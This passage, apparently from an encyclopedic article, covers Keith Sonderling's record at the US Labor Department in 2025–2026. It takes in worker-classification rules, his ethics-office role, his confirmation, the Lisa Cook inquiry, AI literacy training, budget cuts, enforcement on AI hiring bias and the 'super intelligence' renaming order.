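In two other disputes, the department continued work that Sonderling had begun at the Wage and Hour Division. In one, it set out to rescind the Biden administration's 2024 rule on who counts as an independent contractor. Under that rule, employers are to weigh six factors together, without giving any of them more weight in advance. The first Trump administration's rule, from January 2021, had given most weight to how much control the worker has over the work and whether the worker can make a profit or a loss.

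The choice matters most when the factors conflict. For example, a courier might pick her own hours and be able to earn more by choosing better orders, but need no special skill and do the work that the delivery company sells. She would probably be a contractor based on the two main factors, but the other factors could make her an employee under the 2024 rule.

Sonderling defended the earlier approach at his 2025 hearing. He said the first Trump administration had used standards the Supreme Court had approved, rather than inventing a new one, and had made them easier to understand. Cassidy said more than 27 million gig workers relied on the flexibility of independent work. Murray said the change would cost workers $3.7 billion a year, which she called a conservative estimate.

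Clarity alone is a weak argument for this rule, because clearer rules help both sides but can favor either one. The flexibility argument isn't decisive either, because the FLSA allows employers to let employees choose their own hours. A stronger argument for the change is that some companies would offer less work, or impose fixed shifts, if they had to pay overtime and track every hour.

The second dispute is over joint employers, companies that share legal responsibility for a worker's wages. For example, if a cleaning contractor fails to pay a janitor it sent to an office building, she can also claim the money from the building's owner if the owner is a joint employer. In 2026 the department was pursuing a new rule to narrow this responsibility, as Sonderling had proposed in 2019.

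He told the committee in 2025 that a broad standard hurts small businesses and their employees. Franchise owners, for instance, may lose independence if the parent company fears liability and supervises them more closely. Murray objected that large companies could avoid paying when a contractor steals wages or breaks child labor laws. This matters most when the contractor has no money left, because the janitor may have nobody else to collect from.

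### The ethics post

On June 23, 2026, Trump also made Sonderling acting director of the Office of Government Ethics. The office sets the executive branch's conflict-of-interest rules and reviews senior officials' financial disclosures. Trump had fired its Senate-confirmed director in February 2025 and had since given the job to other serving officials, including Veterans Affairs Secretary Doug Collins.

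Six days after the appointment, Trump announced that he would nominate Sonderling as Secretary of Labor. Associated Press' *Trump nominates acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling to be agency's permanent chief* (2026) quoted Trump praising Sonderling's "dedication to delivering strong results". The ethics office reviews the finances of every Cabinet nominee, so Sonderling now led the office responsible for checking his own disclosures. An acting director can recuse himself and leave the review to career staff, but those staff still work for him.

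The problem continued after his confirmation because he kept both jobs. A director who is also in the Cabinet may have to tell fellow members, or the president who appointed him, that a financial interest is improper. He would have little protection if they objected, since Trump can remove him from either post.

Hassan raised the ethics post at his second hearing, on July 16, according to PLANADVISER. She returned to her 2025 question about what he would do if the president directed him to break the law. He had answered then, "President Trump would never ask me to do that." That was a poor answer even for a deputy secretary because it avoided her question, and an ethics director has to be willing to consider that the president might be wrong.

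### The July 2026 hearing and confirmation

Sonderling's supporters stressed his experience. Rick Scott, who had introduced him in 2025, said he was without a doubt qualified, and the US Chamber of Commerce backed him. Cassidy praised him for "championing policies that provide regulatory clarity" on contractors, Safety+Health reported in *OSHA ‘replenishing’ inspector corps, Keith Sonderling says during confirmation hearing*. In his opening statement, Sonderling said the department's accomplishments included helping employers follow the law, making rules clearer and widening retirement investment options.

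Murray acknowledged Sonderling's experience but argued that it made him answerable for the department's record. "You are not a bystander," she told him, since he had been deputy from March 2025 and in charge since April 2026. She said the department had fired 90% of the staff in the office that polices federal contractors without the four months' notice its own union contract required. She also said it had stood by while the administration took collective bargaining rights from more than a million federal workers.

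Murray also objected to a video that the department's official account posted in January 2026 with the caption "One Homeland. One People. One Heritage." She said historians had recognized an echo of a Nazi slogan. Chavez-DeRemer was still Secretary when the video was posted, but Murray described such posts as a pattern under Sonderling's leadership.

Murray also accused him of weakening the department's ability to pursue wage theft and child labor cases. Sonderling told the committee that the department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration was "replenishing" its inspectors, which implied that their numbers had fallen.

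News From The States reported that several Democrats also questioned him about the Education Department, which Trump had promised to close. A partnership between the two departments had moved some of Education's program money and staff to Labor, and Sonderling defended it. There is a case for bringing career training together, and in 2025 he had told senators he wanted more federal education money to reach students learning a trade. Murray saw the partnership as a way to help Trump abolish the Education Department, which only Congress can do.

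HR Brew's *Trump's pick to lead DOL testifies before Congress* noted that Sonderling was already running the department at the time of the hearing, so those present did not have to guess how he would lead it. Spezzamonte (2026), in *DOL Chief Nom Sonderling To Get Full Senate Vote*, reported that the committee advanced his nomination on July 30 over Democrats' objections.

The full Senate confirmed him on September 30 by 47 votes to 41 (CBS News, *Senate confirms Keith Sonderling as labor secretary*, 2026). It voted just before senators left to campaign for the midterm elections (Freking, *Senate approves Trump's pick to lead the Labor Department*, 2026), and twelve of them did not vote. No Democrat supported him (McIntosh, *Trump labor secretary confirmed*, 2026). He took the oath on October 2 and, at 43, became the youngest person to hold the office.

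### The committee on Lisa Cook

A week later Trump gave him a task unrelated to labor. The presidential memorandum *Establishment of a Committee of Inquiry to Investigate Allegations of False Statements* (2026) set up a panel to look into Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Sonderling sits on it with Kevin Hassett, Trump's top economic adviser, and Andrea Lucas, who now leads the EEOC.

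Trump has accused Cook of committing mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the Fed. She denies it, and prosecutors have not charged her. By law, a president can remove a Fed governor only "for cause", and no president has done so. Trump tried in August 2025, but the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that Cook could stay while her lawsuit continued. The justices suggested in a footnote that he could try again if he gave her adequate notice and a chance to respond.

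The committee is meant to provide that chance, and it will recommend whether there is cause to fire her. Her lawyer, Abbe Lowell, called the committee "demonstrably biased" in an October 13 letter, according to *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (Rugaber, 2026). All three members owe their current positions to Trump, who had publicly accused Cook and tried to fire her before he appointed them. Sonderling also serves at Trump's pleasure as acting ethics director, a role that might otherwise have added some independence to the panel.

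The White House first set the hearing for November 5, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort* (2026). Lowell replied that Cook had official meetings in Europe and could not appear until after the Fed's policy meeting on December 8 and 9. The hearing is now set for December 14, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fed Governor Lisa Cook refuses White House hearing on Dec. 14* (2026).

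On November 17 Cook refused to take part. Lowell wrote that the panel appeared to be "a façade designed to obscure a predetermined decision", in a letter quoted in ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Administration officials had warned her on November 3 that the committee might draw "adverse inferences" if she stayed away. They have also threatened to hold the hearing without her.

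## AI policy at the Labor Department

When he was at the EEOC, Sonderling talked mainly about how employers use AI to judge workers, but at the Labor Department he talks mainly about how workers can learn to use it themselves. This is partly because the EEOC polices discrimination and has no money for training, while the Labor Department gives out billions of dollars a year for it, largely through the states.

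The new agenda came from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to the Department of Labor, its tasks under the plan included prioritizing AI skills in training grants, paying for quick retraining of people who lose their jobs to AI, and opening a research hub to track AI's effect on jobs and wages. Later that year, Sonderling wrote in *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America’s workforce* that the greatest challenge would probably be "the speed of the change itself" rather than job loss. He said the hub would open in January 2026.

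Trump's April 2025 order on AI education had already assigned some of this work to the Secretary of Labor, then Chavez-DeRemer. The order gave the deputy secretary no separate role, so Sonderling's part was to help carry it out.

### The AI literacy framework

On February 13, 2026, the department published its AI literacy framework, a guide for anyone who trains workers. AI literacy is the department's term for the basic skills needed to use and judge AI tools at work. The framework concentrates on generative AI, which produces text, images and other material on request. The Department of Labor divides the subject into five content areas:

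- understanding AI principles, such as why a chatbot can state something false with confidence
- exploring AI uses, such as drafting reports or transcribing audio
- directing AI effectively, by giving it clear instructions and the background it needs
- evaluating AI outputs, by checking facts and looking for gaps or faulty logic
- using AI responsibly, which includes protecting confidential data and answering for the result

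The Department of Labor also sets out seven principles for teaching these skills. Workers should learn by using AI on real tasks, in the context of their own industry, and alongside human skills such as judgment. Training programs should address obstacles like poor internet access, offer a route to more advanced skills, prepare the managers and counselors who support learners, and update the material as AI changes. For example, a hospital might have its clerks draft a letter with a chatbot, compare it with one they wrote themselves, and discuss the chatbot's mistakes.

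Sonderling promoted the department's AI literacy framework but did not sign it. Two other department officials, Mack and Stockton, called it "voluntary guidance" in their notice to state agencies and colleges, *The U.S. Department of Labor's Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework* (2026). Bloomberg Law noted in *Labor Agency Pushes Employers to Better Train Workers on AI Use* (2026) that the framework sets no new rules.

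The department also promotes AI literacy through its grants. That February, Sonderling told State of the Net, an internet policy conference in Washington, that the department was starting to ask applicants, "What is the AI literacy piece to this grant?", according to MeriTalk. In March he told an OpenAI forum that applicants now "have to prove to us" that their training includes AI, for example by explaining how they teach it to nurses (OpenAI, *Preparing the Workforce for AI*, 2026). A state agency can ignore the framework, but it may need to include some AI training to get a grant. The department lets each program choose its method, so a short module might be enough, depending on how strictly officials judge applications.

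All five content areas treat AI as a tool that workers use, and none covers employers' use of AI to screen applicants, monitor staff or decide whom to dismiss, which had been Sonderling's subject at the EEOC.

### A course by text message

On March 24, 2026, the department launched "Make America AI-Ready", a free seven-day course that takes about ten minutes a day. Anyone can take it by texting "READY" to 20202. The department developed the course with Arist, an education technology company, and chose to deliver it by text message to reach people without a laptop or good internet access. The department aimed it at people who are "a little fearful of or unsure about AI", according to Axios' *Labor Department launches AI literacy course* (2026).

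Castleman, Hafferty and colleagues (2026), in *Make America AI Ready*, reviewed all seven lessons of the department's AI course for a Princeton technology policy center. They called the course a useful start and praised its insistence that people check AI's output. But the course's privacy advice is inconsistent. The fourth day's lesson encourages learners to paste in their résumé and share their monthly expenses, and the fifth recommends asking AI about medical symptoms, but the last warns them never to share medical records or income data. The reviewers also suspected that AI had written some of the material without the department disclosing it.

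They also found very little about work in the course, which skips over how AI is changing hiring, performance monitoring and layoffs, although the department exists to protect workers. The omission comes from the framework, whose five areas the lessons follow. The course teaches people to check a chatbot's answers, but doesn't cover the possibility that software has rejected their job applications. In 2024 Sonderling had called the lack of disclosure to applicants "the biggest issue" in enforcing the law on AI hiring.

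A week after the launch, Taylor Stockton, the department's chief innovation officer, said it had received "tremendous positive feedback". But GovCIO Media & Research's *DOL’s AI-Ready Initiative Gains Early Traction with Nationwide Rollout* did not say how many people had enrolled or finished, so it is unclear whether the course reached the nervous beginners it was meant for or mostly people who already used AI. HR Brew (2026) reported that the department had also agreed to work with the National Science Foundation on AI literacy. The department also has a portal for AI in apprenticeships.

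### Apprenticeships and a smaller budget

Sonderling wants to extend registered apprenticeships, in which people earn a wage while they train, from the building trades to technology, finance and health care. At the OpenAI forum he suggested that a high school graduate who can code could start at a company like OpenAI at 18. He also cited an estimate that the country needs 140,000 more workers to build data centers. These jobs pay well, but an electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so it would not quickly help an office worker who loses her job this year.

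In May 2026, as acting Secretary, he asked Congress to cut the department's funding by $2.6 billion. In *Statement of Keith Sonderling* (2026), he proposed merging 12 training grants into one worth $3.4 billion, $1.2 billion less than the separate programs cost. He argued that the current programs overlap and waste money on administration, and that states know best what their employers need. States would have to spend at least 10% of the new grant on apprenticeships. He did not mention a minimum share for AI training, and he mentioned AI only in a request to improve the workplace safety agency's data systems.

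Senators from both parties asked how apprenticeships could grow with less money, according to CC Daily's *Déjà vu at DOL budget hearing* (2026). Susan Collins, the Maine Republican who chairs the Appropriations Committee, also objected to closing Job Corps, a training program for young people from low-income families (Bloomberg Government's *Key Senators Reject Trump’s Proposed Cuts to Labor Department* (2026)).

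The proposed cut is about a quarter of the money, and any savings on paperwork from merging programs are unlikely to make up for all of it. The cut also fits poorly with Sonderling's forecast that "every single job is going to become an AI job". He could point out, though, that the department had added more than 400,000 apprentices since January 2025.

### The "gloom and doom narrative"

Sonderling expects AI to change most jobs rather than eliminate them. He told the State of the Net audience that AI would take over repetitive work, and said of workers' fear of it, "You wouldn't feel that way if you understood the basics of the technology."

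People who have never used an AI tool may overestimate what it can do, but a worker can understand AI well and still have good reason to worry about her employer's plans. At the OpenAI forum, Sonderling imagined software taking over 30% of someone's job and said training should prepare that person for other work. If this happened to ten people in the same office, the employer could find them new work, or it could lay off three and keep seven. Training would help them do the new work, but it wouldn't make the employer offer it.

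He acknowledged that some workers might lose their jobs. He said that "nobody really knows what's going to happen", and that these workers would get rapid retraining for openings that employers had already identified.

At his confirmation hearing in July 2026, Sonderling blamed consultants and the technology industry for a "gloom and doom narrative" about AI and work, the Associated Press reported. He said the department expected AI to make workers more productive and workplaces safer, "but we can't get that information yet". The missing data can't support either his optimism or the pessimists' view.

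Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told Sonderling that Congress needed the data for the "hard choices" ahead. Sonderling said the department was working with the Education Department and the National Science Foundation to "develop that AI curriculum that China has", and that Chinese schools were teaching it "in the second grade" (FedScoop's *Labor Department eyes AI curriculum akin to China's teachings* (2026)). He acknowledged that such lessons could quickly go out of date, and his solution was to have AI companies tell the department what skills they expect employers to need. Tommy Tuberville, an Alabama Republican then running for governor, said he would push for AI lessons in his state's elementary schools.

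The research hub was supposed to handle these agreements with companies, but it had not opened by the hearing, six months after the date Sonderling had given. He said the Bureau of Labor Statistics would eventually take over the question of job losses. The bureau was considering adding questions about AI to its survey of how Americans spend their time. Such questions could show how many people use AI at work and for how long, but not how many lost a job because of it.

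The plan has two other weaknesses. Much of the data would come from companies that sell AI and so have an interest in what it shows. Sonderling also told the OpenAI forum that the department wanted to "take control of that narrative" and ease people's concerns, an awkward aim when the study has not yet produced results. The bureau's independence would help, but Trump fired its head in 2025, and the budget Sonderling presented in May would move it to the Commerce Department.

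### What the jobs figures can settle

National job figures from late 2026 fit Sonderling's view better than they fit predictions of mass unemployment. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October, and the government raised its estimates for August and September by a combined 84,000, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026).

But a national total can hide large losses in particular occupations. An economy that gains 200,000 jobs in health care and construction but loses 35,000 office jobs still shows a net gain of 165,000. A company that stops hiring graduates because software does their work lays nobody off, so the loss is hard to see. Some of the growth may depend on AI spending, and PBS News noted growing doubts about how long that boom can last.

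*Can the Department of Labor's AI Readiness Course Make America AI Ready?*, by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, reports that employers cited AI for nearly 50,000 announced job cuts. That number is small in a country where employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. It may also be too high, because a company may prefer to blame AI rather than admit that sales are weak. In March, Axios reported that the promise of AI had caused more job losses than the technology itself, as companies reorganized around it. Knowing how to use a chatbot would not have saved the jobs of workers laid off for this reason.

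Besides training, the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, wants workers to be able to bargain over how their employers use AI and wants legal limits on harmful uses such as intrusive monitoring. Building trades unions have more reason to welcome Sonderling's plans because data centers bring them work.

### The retreat from enforcement

Sonderling had argued at the EEOC that existing law was enough to deal with AI in hiring, but it is enough only if someone enforces it. At his February 2025 hearing, he told the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions that education and outreach "go hand in hand with strong law enforcement".

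The EEOC had already taken its AI guidance off its website in late January, days after Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI. Sonderling had left the commission five months earlier and had no authority over the decision. The removal didn't change anyone's legal duties, because the guidance only explained existing law. But employers lost an official explanation that he had called for and then recommended to them. Companies could again face lawsuits without guidance from the EEOC, a situation he had called unfair in 2021.

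On April 23, 2025, the day he signed the order on AI education, Trump told federal agencies to make disparate impact cases a low priority. He argued that employers who fear such cases will hire by race or sex to make their numbers look balanced. Supporters of disparate impact liability answer that employers can defend a test that the job requires. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close the remaining complaints based only on disparate impact.

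This matters more for software than for human managers. Suppose a screening tool learns from past hiring to mark down applicants with employment gaps, and so rejects more women because they took time off to raise children. Since nobody intended this, the women's only possible claim is disparate impact. The EEOC can still pursue an employer that programs an age limit into its software, but the tools Sonderling used to warn about mostly learn their biases from data.

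Applicants can still sue over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991 and a president cannot repeal a statute by executive order. An applicant must first file a charge with the EEOC, but she can then ask for permission to sue on her own, as Derek Mobley did before suing Workday. The EEOC can demand an employer's hiring records during an investigation, while an applicant usually has to file a lawsuit and survive a motion to dismiss before she sees any. If she wins a disparate impact case under Title VII, she can get back pay and her lawyer's fees, but no damages for distress and no punitive damages. Few lawyers will take such a case for one applicant who missed out on one job, so most of these cases need a large group of plaintiffs.

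Sonderling has also contributed to the retreat. In his May 2026 budget statement, he asked Congress to abolish the office that polices federal contractors and move its remaining duties to a new civil rights office. He said the contractor office had "no statutory foundation", which is true only of the work based on the order Trump had rescinded. That work did not depend on complaints, so it was well suited to finding bias in hiring software.

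Sonderling came closest to addressing this problem at the OpenAI forum, where he promised new guidance on AI from the EEOC and other agencies. He did not mention the disparate impact order. New guidance would help employers who want to follow the law but do little for someone rejected by a company that ignores it.

### State AI laws

Some states and cities have passed their own rules on AI in hiring. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national policy and warned that a "fragmented patchwork of state regulations" could slow AI development, GovCIO Media & Research reported. A company that hires in 20 states with the same software might have to meet several definitions of bias and run a different audit for each. Small employers would find this hardest because they have no compliance staff.

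Sonderling now serves in the administration that is making this argument, but at the EEOC he had welcomed New York City's yearly bias audits.

The states' case has become stronger as federal enforcement has shrunk. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 requires employers to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, which is the disclosure Sonderling said was missing. It also bans uses with a discriminatory effect, which preserves a form of disparate impact liability in the state. Employers have long dealt with rules that differ by state, since Title VII lets states pass stricter discrimination laws and the FLSA lets them set higher minimum wages.

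A national law that required notice and audits could replace most of these state rules without much loss to applicants. If Congress blocked the state laws without replacing them, an applicant in Illinois would lose the right to know that AI had been used on her application, a right that federal law does not provide.

### From "AI" to "super intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, the day before the Senate confirmed Sonderling as Secretary, Trump signed an order titled *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order makes "super intelligence", or "SI", the government's preferred term for AI in official documents, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).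 Politico described the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development", as quoted in *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (Political Wire, 2026).

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a machine that far outperforms people at almost everything, often when debating whether humans could control it. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the government's term more aspirational than accurate.

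The new wording makes Sonderling's official biography misleading. The U.S. Department of Labor now says that at the EEOC he became "a leading global voice on super intelligence in the workplace." He worked there on ordinary AI, such as software that ranks résumés and scores interviews. At the OpenAI forum, he talked about jobs, training and workplace rules, but not about wider risks such as losing control of advanced AI.
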